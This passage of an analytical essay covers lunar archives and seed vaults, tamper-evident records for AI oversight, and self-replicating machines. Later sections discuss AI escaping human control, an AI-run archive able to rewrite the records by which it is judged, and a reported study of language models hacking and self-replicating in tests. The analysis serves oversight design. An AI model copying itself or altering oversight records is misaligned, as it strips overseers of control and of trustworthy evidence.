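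The laser is more useful for sending information that nobody can load in advance, especially a record of the events leading up to a disaster. At 20 Mbps, a two-gigabyte film takes over 13 minutes to send, as long as a thousand books. Turchin and Denkenberger think that 100 kilobytes of text a day, about 15,000 words, would be enough to reconstruct humanity's last days, and the link could send that in a twenty-fifth of a second. They would add a recorder for these daily reports to their sealed message. If the signal from Earth stopped, the machine would drop its disc down a deep hole and cover it. A budget cut at the ground station would also trigger this, so the machine would need a long delay or a second way to check whether a disaster had happened.

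Whatever the link's capacity, someone has to decide whose records to send first. Ezell and colleagues warn that collecting whatever existing databases contain would reproduce their biases. Many practical skills have never been written down, and some groups have recorded less than others. They want social scientists to help choose the contents, and someone to record undocumented techniques and cultural knowledge while people still remember them. For a settlement trying to restart industry, an engineer's notes on how to repair a pump could be more useful than a whole film archive, and would use much less of the link's capacity.

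### Frozen cells and seeds

A biological store has to keep its contents cold. In 2021, the aerospace researcher Jekan Thanga and his colleagues at the University of Arizona proposed putting one in the Moon's lava tubes, which are tunnels left by ancient lava flows. Preserving 6.7 million species at 50 samples each would mean sending 335 million samples on about 250 rocket launches, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Sending DNA From Earth’s 6.7 Million Species to the Moon*. Building the store would take more launches, and some species might need 500 samples to recover enough genetic diversity.

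The tubes lie 80 to 100 metres below the surface, which protects them from radiation and all but the largest meteorites. They stay at about −20 °C, but Thanga wants −180 °C for seeds and −196 °C for stem cells. In an interview with BBC Sky at Night Magazine (*A Lunar Ark seed vault on the Moon could ensure Earth's survival*), he called refrigeration the last piece of engineering to work out. The ark would run on solar panels on the surface, outside the tube's protection, and a long power failure would ruin the entire collection.

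Mary Hagedorn of the Smithsonian's National Zoo and Conservation Biology Institute leads a group with a simpler plan. The group's paper, *Safeguarding Earth's biodiversity by creating a lunar biorepository* (BioScience, 2024), proposes using polar craters whose floors get no sunlight. Some of these stay at or below −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, so the store would need no power. It would start with fibroblasts, connective-tissue cells that technicians can take from a small piece of skin. Laboratories can turn fibroblasts into stem cells and use those for cloning. Frozen fibroblasts can stay alive for hundreds of years, according to Universe Today's *Scientists Want to Use the Moon to Safeguard Earth's Biodiversity*.

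The team is practising on the starry goby, a small Hawaiian fish. The team plans to freeze the goby's cells and test packaging for them under space-like conditions on Earth and then, if possible, on the International Space Station. Priority would go to endangered animals, pollinators, species that shape their ecosystems and species that could help people live in space. The project is at an early stage, though its leaders have made a fuller case for it in *Expanding Astrobiology* (Hagedorn, Parenti and colleagues, 2026).

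The choice of crater depends on how long the samples must be stored. Turchin and Denkenberger put the temperature of Shackleton, the best-known crater at the south pole, at 88 to 90 K (about −184 °C). They calculate that a rise of 10 degrees in this range speeds up chemical decay a hundredfold. Liquid nitrogen slows decay by a factor of 700 trillion compared with body temperature. Even at a hundred times the liquid-nitrogen rate, a thousand years in Shackleton would do as much chemical damage as a few thousandths of a second at body temperature. Over 100 million years, the damage would equal about seven and a half minutes at body temperature, well over the one minute that Turchin and Denkenberger allow. For storage that long, they point to colder sites such as Hermite, a crater near the north pole at 26 K.

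Cold does not stop radiation damage, however, and frozen cells cannot repair themselves. According to Highfield in *Wanted*, Hagedorn's team is considering antioxidants and shields of water, lead or cement. Shields can reduce cosmic rays, but they cannot block radiation from the small amount of radioactive potassium inside all living tissue. This is one reason to doubt that cells could stay viable for nearly as long as engraved metal stays readable.

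The lunar scientist Benjamin Greenhagen, who was not involved in the proposal, raised other difficulties in Science News' *Scientists want to send endangered species’ cells to the moon*. Sunlight reflected from nearby slopes sometimes warms some shadowed craters, so the store might need temperature control after all. Lunar dust gets into seals and moving parts. Some communities hold the Moon sacred, and Greenhagen thinks the team should consult them before anyone places biological material there.

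### Objections to vaults as insurance

A lunar vault is useful after a disaster only if survivors can recover its contents. Burke (2018), in *Moon Village as Host of a Lunar Archive*, supports the idea of an archive and thinks existing robotic methods could deliver and maintain one, but he describes recovering the information after a disaster as an unsolved problem. Survivors who had lost their libraries would probably also have lost the rockets needed to reach the vault.

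The chemist Robert Shapiro proposed that a lunar sanctuary could send its contents to Earth by radio. Turchin and Denkenberger call this a weak idea, because anyone able to keep a radio receiver working could also keep a copy of the data. This seems right for text, since all of Wikipedia fits on a memory card. They add that the transmitters would fail within a few hundred years.

Ezell and colleagues have a better answer, since their readers would already be on the Moon. But people who depend on supplies from Earth would die soon after the supplies stopped, and Ezell and colleagues accept that recovery depends on how self-sufficient the settlement is. No such settlement exists, and Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that even a colony of 10 to 100 people would be fully sustainable, though it might hold out for five to ten years. Thanga's answer is similar, except that the trip would be from the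 Moon to Earth. His ark would have a transport base that did not rely on Earth, and the trip takes much less fuel in that direction because the Moon's gravity is weak. The base would also have to survive on its own, and the fuel for the flight would have to be there already.

Stores on Earth are cheaper and easier to reach than lunar vaults. The Memory of Mankind project buries ceramic tablets, expected to last a million years, in an Austrian salt mine. Finland's Onkalo repository, where engineers plan to keep nuclear waste 420 metres down in granite for at least 100,000 years, could hold a set of discs at almost no extra cost. For animal cells, *Assessing the tolerance to room temperature and viability of freeze-dried mice spermatozoa* reports a preservation method that needs neither liquid nitrogen nor special storage. The researchers had earlier suggested lunar tunnels as an ideal place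 for sperm and eggs, but now consider them unrealistic and highly expensive with current technology. Sperm alone cannot restore a species, and the results are for mice.

Supporters of biological vaults reply that stores on Earth share the same weaknesses. Hagedorn points out that Hurricane Katrina destroyed many collections in New Orleans when electricity and liquid nitrogen ran out, and that even the Svalbard seed vault in the Arctic has had a flood. These examples are a strong argument against keeping everything in one city but a weaker one for using the Moon, because a few well-separated copies on different continents would also survive a hurricane.

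The lunar copy helps only in the few disasters that destroy every good copy on Earth but leave somebody on the Moon or able to get there. A small enough archive may still be worth sending. At £1.2 million per kilogram, a price that one company quoted before 2018, a 20-gram disc costs about £24,000 to deliver. Thanga's ark would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Hagedorn's team expects its store to cost about five times as much to build as one on Earth and less to maintain, according to The New York Sun's *Scientists Want To Send Frozen Endangered Animals to the Moon for Safekeeping*. That looks optimistic, because Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that a single purpose-built lander with a drill could easily cost $1 billion. At that price, the equivalent store on Earth would have to cost $200 million for the ratio to hold.

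Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that their scheme is unlikely to succeed, because it depends on six conditions. The catastrophe must kill all humans but spare other animals, and no disaster of that size can follow. A new civilisation must then evolve, the message must last, somebody must find it, and the finders must be willing and able to recreate humans. If each condition had an independent 50% chance, all six would hold about 1.6% of the time. Even then, much of the benefit would come from the warning, because the finders would already have a civilisation that might spread through the galaxy without human help.

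They do not claim that a vault is a better use of money than preventing the catastrophe. For now they would spend a few million dollars preparing a good message of 100 gigabytes to a terabyte, put copies on as many lunar landers as would carry them, and leave more copies in nuclear waste stores on Earth. Spivack has reached a similar position from the practical side. He wants so many archives in so many places that no single party could find or control them all. Besides its lunar libraries, the Arch Mission Foundation has planned a vault in an underground laboratory in Switzerland.

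## What a vault could and could not do for AI oversight

A knowledge vault directly does only one of the five jobs of oversight, record-keeping. It could help with verification, because an inspector checking whether a developer has kept a promise needs a reliable copy of that promise. By itself, it cannot write rules, monitor a data centre or stop anyone from breaking the rules. People might use its records to argue for a new rule or to prove a breach in court, but legislators and judges would still have to act.

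None of the best-known vault proposals would have a vault help supervise AI developers. Arch Mission Foundation's *Our Vision* describes the foundation's purpose as preserving and spreading important knowledge for future civilisations. Turchin and Denkenberger intend their vault for a distant future species, and survivors would read Ezell and colleagues' lunar black box only after a disaster.

### How a record can show tampering

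Records are useful for oversight only if people can tell when someone has altered them. The standard method is a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short number called its digital fingerprint. One common function, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one.

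Suppose an AI company promises on 1 March not to release any model that passes more than 5 of 100 tests for helping someone build a biological weapon. It posts the promise on its website, and a newspaper, a university and three governments each publish the text's SHA-256 fingerprint. In September the company's new model passes 8 of the tests, and an employee quietly changes the "5" on the website to "10". Anyone who computes the fingerprint of the new text will find that it does not match the one from March.

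The mismatch proves that the text has changed but does not reveal the earlier wording, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its fingerprint. Recovering that wording requires a full copy. It matters little who kept it, since even a copy from a stranger's laptop could be verified against the fingerprint.

In this example, the author is the person most likely to cheat, and could try to prepare two versions with the same fingerprint in advance. Researchers have done this with MD5, an older function. An archive meant to last for decades should therefore publish fingerprints from at least two functions, in case one fails.

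Incident reports are harder to handle because they may contain personal data or describe a security hole. A company could publish only the fingerprint and show the report to a regulator later. If the report were short and predictable, an outsider could try likely wordings until one matched the fingerprint. To prevent this, the company should add a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint.

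The company could still cheat by writing two reports, one blaming the model and one blaming a contractor, publishing both fingerprints, and later showing whichever report suited it. The remedy is to number the reports and include in each the previous report's fingerprint. Altering report 12 would then change the fingerprint recorded in report 13, and so on up to the latest. A regulator could also ask to see every report in the series. Blockchains link their records in the same way.

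None of this ensures that a report is true. If a company lies in its original report, the fingerprint will still be valid, and if it never writes a report, there is nothing to compare.

Fingerprints could also help an inspector check that the model running in a data centre is the one that passed its safety tests. The inspector would need access to the computers. Even slight retraining would change the fingerprint, so a mismatch would be a reason to repeat the tests but would not show that the model had become more dangerous.

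### What a lunar copy would add

Sending fingerprints to the Moon would be easy because many can be combined into one. An archivist can pair up the documents' fingerprints, take a fingerprint of each pair, and repeat until one is left. For a million documents this takes 20 rounds, and the owner of any one document can later prove it was included by producing 20 other fingerprints. A lunar store could therefore cover a day's AI safety records from the whole world by receiving a single 32-byte number, and a century of daily numbers would fill about 1.2 megabytes.

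Keeping a copy of the records on the Moon might not add enough protection to be worth doing. Suppose ten countries each keep a full copy, and each has a 10% chance of losing or falsifying it within a century. If these failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion. An equally reliable copy on the Moon would lower that chance to one in 100 billion, a negligible improvement.

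If there were also a 1% chance of an event that ruined every copy on Earth, that event would account for nearly all the risk of losing the archive, and storing a copy in an eleventh country would not help. A lunar copy with a 90% chance of surviving the event would cut the risk to about 0.1%.

But a lunar vault would help oversight only if the event that destroyed the copies on Earth left both regulators and AI systems for them to oversee. A war that destroyed the archives of ten countries would probably also destroy many regulators and data centres. The more relevant danger is an attacker, human or AI, who breaks into computer networks and alters all ten copies at once. Film or engraved metal in ten basements would protect against that as well as a lunar vault would, and a lawyer could consult it the same day, whereas reading a sealed lunar record would take a space mission.

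A computer on the Moon could answer questions by radio, but readers would have to trust whoever ran the ground station. Engineers could reduce this problem by having the computer sign its answers with a secret key that never leaves the Moon. One advantage of a sealed lunar copy is that other countries would probably notice a launch to tamper with it. That might justify adding a few grams of engraved fingerprints to a lander already going to the Moon.

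### The Svalbard seed vault

The best working model of a shared vault is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic archipelago. It opened in 2008 and holds more than 1.4 million seed samples from 134 institutions, according to Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*. The samples are duplicates from genebanks, the collections that supply plant breeders and researchers.

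Norway owns the Svalbard Global Seed Vault building, but depositors own the seeds they store there. The vault's *Purpose, operations and organisation* explains that, under "black box" conditions, only the depositor may open a box or ask for its return. NordGen, the Nordic countries' shared genebank, runs the vault and signs agreements with depositors on behalf of the Norwegian government. The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021) sets out the terms.

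Storage is free for depositors. NordGen's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts Norway's construction costs at about €8.3 million and the running costs at about €1 million a year, which Norway shares with the Crop Trust, an international organisation that supports genebanks. After meltwater repeatedly leaked into the entrance tunnel, Norway spent another €20 million on an upgrade, more than twice the original construction cost. This is a reason to worry about the cost of maintaining a vault on the Moon.

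The Syrian civil war was the first serious test of the rules. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept a genebank near Aleppo with many varieties of crops suited to dry land. Between 2008 and 2014, ICARDA sent 116,476 samples to Svalbard, about four-fifths of the collection it held in trust at the Aleppo genebank. Another 13,939 went to Turkey's national genebank, according to Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard*.

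When the war made it impossible to maintain the genebank, ICARDA asked for its seeds back from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault. Crop Trust's *Sowing the Seeds for Tomorrow* reports that the first shipment, in 2015, contained 128 boxes with 38,073 samples. ICARDA withdrew another 52,451 in 2017 and the last 24,049 in 2019. Its staff planted the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco, harvested new ones and began returning duplicates to the vault, which had received 42,729 of them by the time of the last withdrawal. Because ICARDA had owned the seeds throughout, it did not have to justify the withdrawals to a committee of governments.

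Svalbard's black-box rule works well for seeds but would work badly for AI incident reports. An AI company could withdraw its report the day before an investigation, and nobody else could read it before then. An oversight archive would need to let depositors add records but never remove them, and let outsiders open them under agreed conditions. Somebody would also have to check what the records contain, whereas Svalbard's staff scan boxes for anything that isn't seeds but don't check which seeds are inside.

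### Location or rules

The Arctic World Archive, on the same archipelago, stores information. Piql, a private Norwegian company, and the state-owned mining company Store Norske opened it in a disused coal mine in 2017. Piql writes clients' files onto photographic film, which needs no electricity to survive and which nobody can alter over the internet. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, deposited a large snapshot of public software there in 2020. The film would suit AI safety records well, but depositors rely on a contract with a company, whereas a government backs the seed vault.

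Both archives are on Svalbard, where a 1920 treaty recognises Norway's sovereignty and bars use of the islands for war. NordGen says that Norwegian restrictions on importing genetically modified organisms keep such seeds out of the seed vault. A host country's laws on privacy, copyright or state secrets could similarly limit what an AI archive holds.

Cold and remoteness help preserve the contents of the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, but its rules probably do more to explain why people trust it. The governing body of the international treaty on crop genetic resources endorsed the vault in 2007 and receives a report from Norway every two years, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). NordGen also publishes a yearly report, most recently the *Seed Vault Annual Progress Report 2025*. Depositors risk little because the vault asks them to keep another duplicate elsewhere.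 If Norway ever seized the boxes, they would lose only a second backup.

An abandoned American project suggests that a neutral location is not enough. In 2018 the US Air Force began exploring a seed vault on the Moon with the Crop Trust, Airbus and others. Stuckenberg, who took part, recalls in *The ultimate backup* (2025) that the Crop Trust wanted to include China and US defence leaders refused. The project lost momentum when its military supporters retired or changed posts. He is only one participant, and he wants to revive the idea, but his account fits the general pattern, since the partners could not agree on who could join even though nobody owns the Moon. Location still matters somewhat, because few countries would trust AI records to a host racing to build the technology itself.

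### Selection, access and keys

Whoever runs an archive decides what goes into it and who can read it, and both are forms of political power. Hope and Ludlow (2025), in *Farewell to Westphalia*, give the example of Mexico, where until a few years ago a single notary's office could hold the only record of who owned a property. An owner could lose a house if somebody bribed or threatened the office into changing one document. They also cite the philosopher Jacques Derrida's observation that archives can hide documents as well as preserve them.

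Hope and Ludlow want records spread among many holders, so that no one can easily alter, destroy or hide them. They advocate blockchain technology and may expect too much of it, though one of their section headings is "Nothing is 100% decentralised". Derrida's point is a particular problem for a lunar vault, where a document would be very safe but almost nobody could read it.

AI companies already have much of this power, because they hold most of the evidence about their own systems. Reser (2022), in *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory*, predicts that it will grow as each large company builds up a private body of machine-generated knowledge, keeps the supporting evidence inside and releases only polished summaries to the public. Outsiders would then depend on the company even to learn what there was to check.

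The choice of contents matters far more for oversight than for a general library. Project Gutenberg, a volunteer project that digitises books, chose 20 "important books" for an Arch Mission library, according to Scientific American's *DNA-Coded “Lunar Library” Aims to Preserve Civilization for Millennia*. Readers may disagree with the selection, but it does not help anyone avoid blame. If AI companies chose which incidents to archive, they would be tempted to leave out the worst, and governments would be tempted to leave out military ones. A law could instead require developers to file every incident of certain kinds. One Project proposes that citizens' assemblies decide what developers must disclose. It does not propose a vault, but those decisions could determine which kinds of incidents go into one.

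Funders can also gain influence. Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors seeds and genetic engineering, points out that private companies sit on the Crop Trust's Donor Council alongside governments and foundations. The black-box rule limits what such donors could do with the seeds in Svalbard. An AI archive that took money from AI companies would need a similar limit on its donors.

Confidential reports would need encryption, and somebody would have to hold the key. A method called secret sharing can split the key among several custodians. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each custodian knows one point on the line. A single point is consistent with every possible height, but any two custodians can combine their points to draw the line and find the key. With a more complicated curve, the archive could require any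 five of nine custodians to agree.

If opening a report required key shares from five of nine custodians, four could not open it on their own, but five could block it permanently by refusing to cooperate or losing their shares. The choice of custodians would therefore be as political as the choice of contents. If five custodians belonged to one military alliance, splitting the key would give other countries little protection.

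### An archive run by AI

Reser's proposed "von Neumann's Ark" would give the archive to an AI. He names it after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out how a machine could build copies of itself. The ark would contain most of human knowledge, its own power supply and robots to repair and extend it. It could also rewrite its own program, so that it could continue technological progress if everyone died, and perhaps recreate people from their DNA. Reser suggests placing arks in bunkers, in orbit or on the Moon or Mars. He thinks a prototype that could maintain itself indefinitely might take ten years, and acknowledges that no existing robot can mine and refine the materials an ark would need.

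*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records a related idea from two speakers, who argue that AI-led missions could leave human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule.

The ark has a clear advantage over engraved nickel as insurance for knowledge, because it could repair itself and explain its contents to a finder. But it is doubtful whether the ark would last. A system with a 1% chance of failing each century has about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years and almost none of surviving 100,000. To have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, it must keep reducing its risk of failure. If the risk were 1% in the first century, a quarter of that in the second, a ninth of that in the third and so on, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98%.

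*Survival Strategies* (2008), a mathematical paper, finds that indefinite survival is easier to achieve with many independent copies, since only one has to survive. A single intelligent system has to keep improving its understanding of the world and predict its own behaviour well enough to avoid destroying itself when it changes its program. The paper links this difficulty to the halting problem, the proof that no general procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop.

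The ark is very poorly designed for oversight because its AI would have custody of the records by which people might judge it, and could rewrite them along with its own program. Fingerprints kept elsewhere would reveal the changes, but only if people were still alive and able to check. Reser presents the ark as a safeguard and does not treat its AI as a risk, though he notes that someone could build an ark in secret. But if humanity survived, the ark would itself be an advanced AI that somebody should supervise. A safer design would keep the engraved records physically separate and let the AI read them but never write to them.

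Musk's fear of a rogue superintelligence raises the opposite problem, an AI that tries to destroy the archive. A sealed record could survive an AI that controlled every computer on Earth but had no spacecraft, whereas a lunar computer that accepted updates by radio might not. Once the AI could reach the Moon, burying the record would only slow it down. Spivack's plan to scatter archives too widely for anyone to find them all would help more, especially if nobody kept a complete list of sites. But an AI that had escaped human control would have little reason to hunt for evidence of its misconduct, because no authority would be left to act on it.

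## What counts as self-replicating AI in space

A machine that could make every part needed for its own repairs, as Reser's ark would have to, could also make a second machine. But repair and replication are different activities. Freitas and Zachary (1981), writing about a proposed factory on the Moon, list five things a machine may do: produce something else, repair itself, grow, evolve into a more complex machine, or replicate. Replication differs from the other four because it leaves two complete machines where there was one.

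"Self-replicating AI" can refer to software that copies itself onto other computers and runs there, or to machines that build copies of themselves from raw materials. Such software builds no hardware, and such machines could in principle replicate without any AI.

Ordinary mass production can look much like replication. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant where robots would build other robots with almost no human help. Freitas and Zachary thought the plant might later use some of its own robots to expand, which would count as growth, but the robots it sold would not build plants of their own.

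| Process | What increases | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production | Products that cannot make more of themselves | The capacity of the factory |
| Software self-replication | Running copies of one AI system | Computers the system can get access to |
| Physical self-replication | Machines that can each make more machines | Materials, energy, space and any imported parts |
| AI that designs better AI | The ability of successive systems | Compute, and how hard the research is |

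An AI that designs a better AI need not copy itself, because its successor is a different system. The red lines call combines replication and self-improvement in a single example, but a rule against one would not cover the other. A laboratory could use AI to improve its models for years while keeping every copy secure, and an AI system could spread to a thousand computers without becoming more capable.

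Software and physical replication could also happen together. If an AI ran a lunar factory that built computers, and copied itself onto each one, the number of copies would grow with the factory's output. The factory would be replicating only if it also built more factories.

### Von Neumann's scheme

People once argued that no machine could copy itself, because it would need a complete description of itself to work from. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

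John von Neumann avoided this problem by using the description in two ways. His machine has a *constructor*, which reads a stored description and builds what it specifies, and a *copier*, which duplicates the description without interpreting it. The description covers the constructor, the copier and their controller, but not itself. The constructor builds a new machine from the description, the copier gives the new machine a duplicate, and the controller switches it on. Living cells similarly both read and copy their DNA.

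Von Neumann described a physical self-replicating machine only informally. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) recounts his description of a machine surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one its memory tape calls for, and throws it back if not. Once it has assembled the right parts into a new machine, it copies its tape into that machine. For a rigorous proof, von Neumann used a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. Each square changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He showed that a pattern on such a grid could build a copy of itself.

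The proof shows that self-replication is logically possible but doesn't address where the parts come from. Von Neumann noted that the problem becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. For example, a robot could "reproduce" just by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. Engineers therefore measure a replicator partly by its closure, the share of its own parts, by mass, that it can make without outside supply, which is zero for the fuse-inserting robot.

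### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team in California studied, among other things, a factory on the Moon that could copy itself. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, who edited the results, the factory would start as a 100-tonne "seed". Robots would unload it, put up a small solar array and level the ground. Five paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt soil into slabs of basalt. After a year, the factory would be a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells, drawing about 1.7 megawatts.

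Mining robots would then dig up soil around the edge. A chemical plant would separate it into useful elements, other machines would cast and laser-cut parts, and assembly robots would fit them together. The factory would produce 100 tonnes of its own components each working year, enough for one copy.

The team assumed both the seed mass and the copying time. It picked 100 tonnes as a trial value between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for partly self-replicating lunar factories and 433 tonnes for one carried by an interstellar probe. It then estimated the mass of each subsystem and got a total of 63 to 146 tonnes, which is consistent with the assumption. The team called its figures crude and presented the design as a proof of principle.

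Lunar soil contains most of what such a factory needs, but some elements are very scarce. The team calculated that its own design, which used only 18 elements, would have to process 45 kg of soil per kilogram of product to obtain all of them. A factory using the 84 elements in a profile of American industry would have to process almost 3,000 kg. In either case, 2 to 14 kg would supply more than 90% of the material, so most of the soil would be processed to obtain the last few per cent.

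A factory with all the elements it needs may still be unable to make its own parts. The soil is about one-fifth silicon by mass, but turning silicon into a computer chip takes extremely precise machines, which have parts of their own. Freitas and Gilbreath explain when this chain of tools ends. If a design begins with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, half a new kind of part for the tools, the list grows by 500, then 250, then 125, and ends at about 2,000. If each kind required 0.9 new ones, the list would end at about 10,000. If each required one or more, the list would never end, and the factory could not achieve full closure.

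The team thought complete closure was possible in principle, but expected that importing a few per cent of each copy from Earth would be cheaper at first. It called these imports "vitamin parts" and gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. Earlier studies had estimated that space factories could make 90–96% of what they needed. Those factories were designed to make other products, not to copy themselves, so even 96% is an optimistic estimate for a replicator.

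Closure can also refer to energy and information. The factory's solar roof would supply its energy, but the team considered letting people on Earth control the work by radio. In that case, the machinery would replicate while the intelligence directing it stayed on Earth.

### Doubling, and what 4% does to it

If one factory makes one copy of itself a year and every copy does the same, there are two factories after one year, four after two and 1,024 after ten. The NASA team's table reaches 1,024 in the eleventh working year, because the seed spends the first year setting up. The table also counts two calendar years for every working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle during the two-week lunar night, so setup and ten doublings take 22 years.

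The study claims that output could pass 4 billion tonnes a year within 18 years, roughly humanity's entire industrial output at the time. This assumes that all the factories work together on each new copy so that it can start contributing sooner. Their number would then grow about 2.7-fold each year. With simple doubling, the same table gives about 13 million tonnes after 18 working years, some 300 times less. Growth would also slow as factories ran out of room, since about 3 billion of them would cover the whole Moon.

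Imported parts could stop the doubling much earlier. At 96% closure, each 100-tonne copy needs 4 tonnes of parts from Earth. Suppose that rockets can land only 100 tonnes of these parts a year, and that the factories store any they don't use immediately. Doubling continues for seven years. In the eighth year the stock runs out, and from then on the factories can make only 25 copies a year in total, however many factories there are. After 20 years there are 501 factories, whereas unchecked doubling would have produced more than a million.

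| Closure | Parts from Earth for each 100-tonne copy | Copies possible with ten years' deliveries (1,000 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 100 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 250 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 100 kg | 10,000 |
| 100% | None | No limit from supply |

Growth therefore depends on supply until closure is nearly complete. At 99%, ten years' deliveries would be almost enough for the full ten doublings. But even at 99.9%, 20 years' deliveries would allow only 20,000 copies.

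These figures leave out repairs. If each factory at 96% closure had to replace a tenth of its imported parts every year, it would need 0.4 tonnes of spares. Spares for 250 factories would use up all 100 tonnes, and growth would stop.

A developer could also start small and raise closure over time. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* models an industry that begins with remotely operated machines able to make only some of their own parts. These machines build better ones until the industry needs nothing from Earth. The paper finds that this could take about 20 years and require landing as little as 12 tonnes on the Moon. The resulting industry could have a mass of 156 to 40,000 tonnes, depending on the assumptions.

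### Ellery's machines from lunar materials

Alex Ellery, who proposed the cap on replication cycles, has worked for years on the parts that NASA's team would have imported. *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting* focuses on electric motors and electronics, because rovers, robot arms and 3D printers are all essentially motors and controllers.

Ellery's designs replace materials scarce on the Moon with ones a factory could make there. Electromagnets with silicon-steel cores would replace rare-earth magnets, and nickel or an iron-nickel-cobalt alloy would replace copper wire. Vacuum tubes, which computers used before transistors, would replace chips. A factory could make the tubes from glass, nickel and tungsten without a chip plant. They would form simple neural networks, and Ellery's group has shown that a circuit of two artificial neurons can steer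 a small rover around obstacles.

He also makes an economic case. Investors discount future income, so at 10% a year, a million dollars due in 20 years is worth only about $149,000 today. This counts heavily against space projects, which take a long time to pay off. But if a factory's capacity doubles every year, its income could double too, and each year's income would be worth about 1.8 times the previous year's even after discounting.

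The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the output will sell at a steady price. A million factories selling the same solar panels would push the price down. Ellery's growth figures are also sensitive to his assumptions. He expects one machine to become about a million within six years, with each machine making two copies every six months. If each made only one, there would be 4,096 machines after six years. He admits that attracting investors will be hard.

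By 2017, Ellery's group had built motors with some 3D-printed parts, but it still assembled them by hand and had not yet printed any electronics. Ellery's model for a first replicator was RepRap, a 3D printer that can print its own plastic parts but not its metal parts, motors or circuits. He estimated that a working prototype of a more complete machine would take six years.

His later paper, *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), is more confident. Such probes are often called von Neumann probes, although Ellery avoids that name. He argues that since humans are already developing the technology, any advanced aliens would have done so too, and the absence of their probes suggests that there are no such aliens. "Imminent" seems too strong, because his evidence is mainly printed motors and a proposed way to print circuits. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets a much harder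 standard, requiring a factory to make nearly all of its components and also the tools that make them.

No publicly known machine had met that standard by late 2026, on Earth or in space. Researchers have built simple devices that copy themselves in special surroundings, usually by joining ready-made parts. These devices are closer to von Neumann's imagined machine, which builds copies of itself from a sea of spare parts, than to a factory that starts with soil.

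### Software replication is further along

AI systems have come much closer to copying their own software. Researchers distinguish between a system's capability to copy itself and its propensity to try. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that models had completed the whole process of copying themselves in tests.

That result overtook some of the more cautious assessments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, described mixed performance on tasks relevant to replication and judged that current systems could not reliably combine the abilities needed to escape human control over long periods in the real world. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it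 assessed pointed in opposite directions. The review appeared in October but covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Its rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication.

The newest tests are good evidence that AI systems can copy themselves, at least in the conditions researchers set up. They are much weaker evidence of how inclined systems are to do so, or of whether a copy could survive for long once people were looking for it. A shortage of suitable computers also limits self-replication in space for now, since SpaceX has not yet launched its licensed orbital data centres.

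### SpaceX's plans for the Moon

According to The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania*, Musk announced in February 2026 that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which it could achieve in less than ten years. The city would have a factory for AI satellites and a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher that would throw them into space without rockets (*Musk Embraces the Moon*, 2026).

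Gerut (2026), in *‘Pure insanity’*, reports that Musk later told investors, in August, that robots would help build the factories. They would extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from lunar soil. According to SpaceQ's *Scaling its orbital data centre*, the satellites' heavy solar arrays and radiators would come from the Moon, while chips would at first come from Earth. Launching a given mass from the Moon takes about one-twentieth of the energy needed from Earth, so it makes sense to build the heavy parts there and import the light ones that are difficult to make.

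SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, is more restrained. It lists a lunar economy among the company's growth strategies but describes the mass driver only as something the company intends to build. The filing also warned that lunar industry relied on unproven technologies and might never be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Companies have to disclose such risks, so the warning does not mean SpaceX expects to fail.

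The existing hardware is mostly for transport. SpaceX flew its Starship rocket for the fifteenth time in November 2026 and caught the returning upper stage at the launch tower. A reporter who toured the factory that weekend saw a nose cone with windows, possibly for the lunar version (*I got to tour SpaceX's Starfactory facility in Starbase, Texas*). In October the company was aiming for a first lunar landing in late 2027 but still had to demonstrate refuelling in orbit (*SpaceX готовит высадку на Луну уже в 2027 году*, 2026). NASA has also chosen SpaceX as one of eight companies that may compete for up to $10 billion in contracts to deliver cargo to the Moon (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*).

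The lunar factories and mass driver are still plans. Gerut's interviewees mention abrasive dust, extreme temperatures and two-week nights that would probably require nuclear power. A former SpaceX engineer told her that Musk's dates are usually a few years too optimistic, which implies that the work does get done, but late.

Even if SpaceX succeeds, its factories may not be replicators. A plant that makes satellites is mass-producing them, however few people work there. A city that used lunar metal to add workshops would be growing, but it would replicate physically only if its machines could make another complete set of machines. SpaceX does not need that to reach its stated goal. Musk wants Starship eventually to carry a million tonnes a year to orbit. If even a small part of that capacity could reach the Moon, SpaceX could expand by sending more machinery and would have less reason to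 pay for the last few per cent of closure.

### A factory that imports its chips

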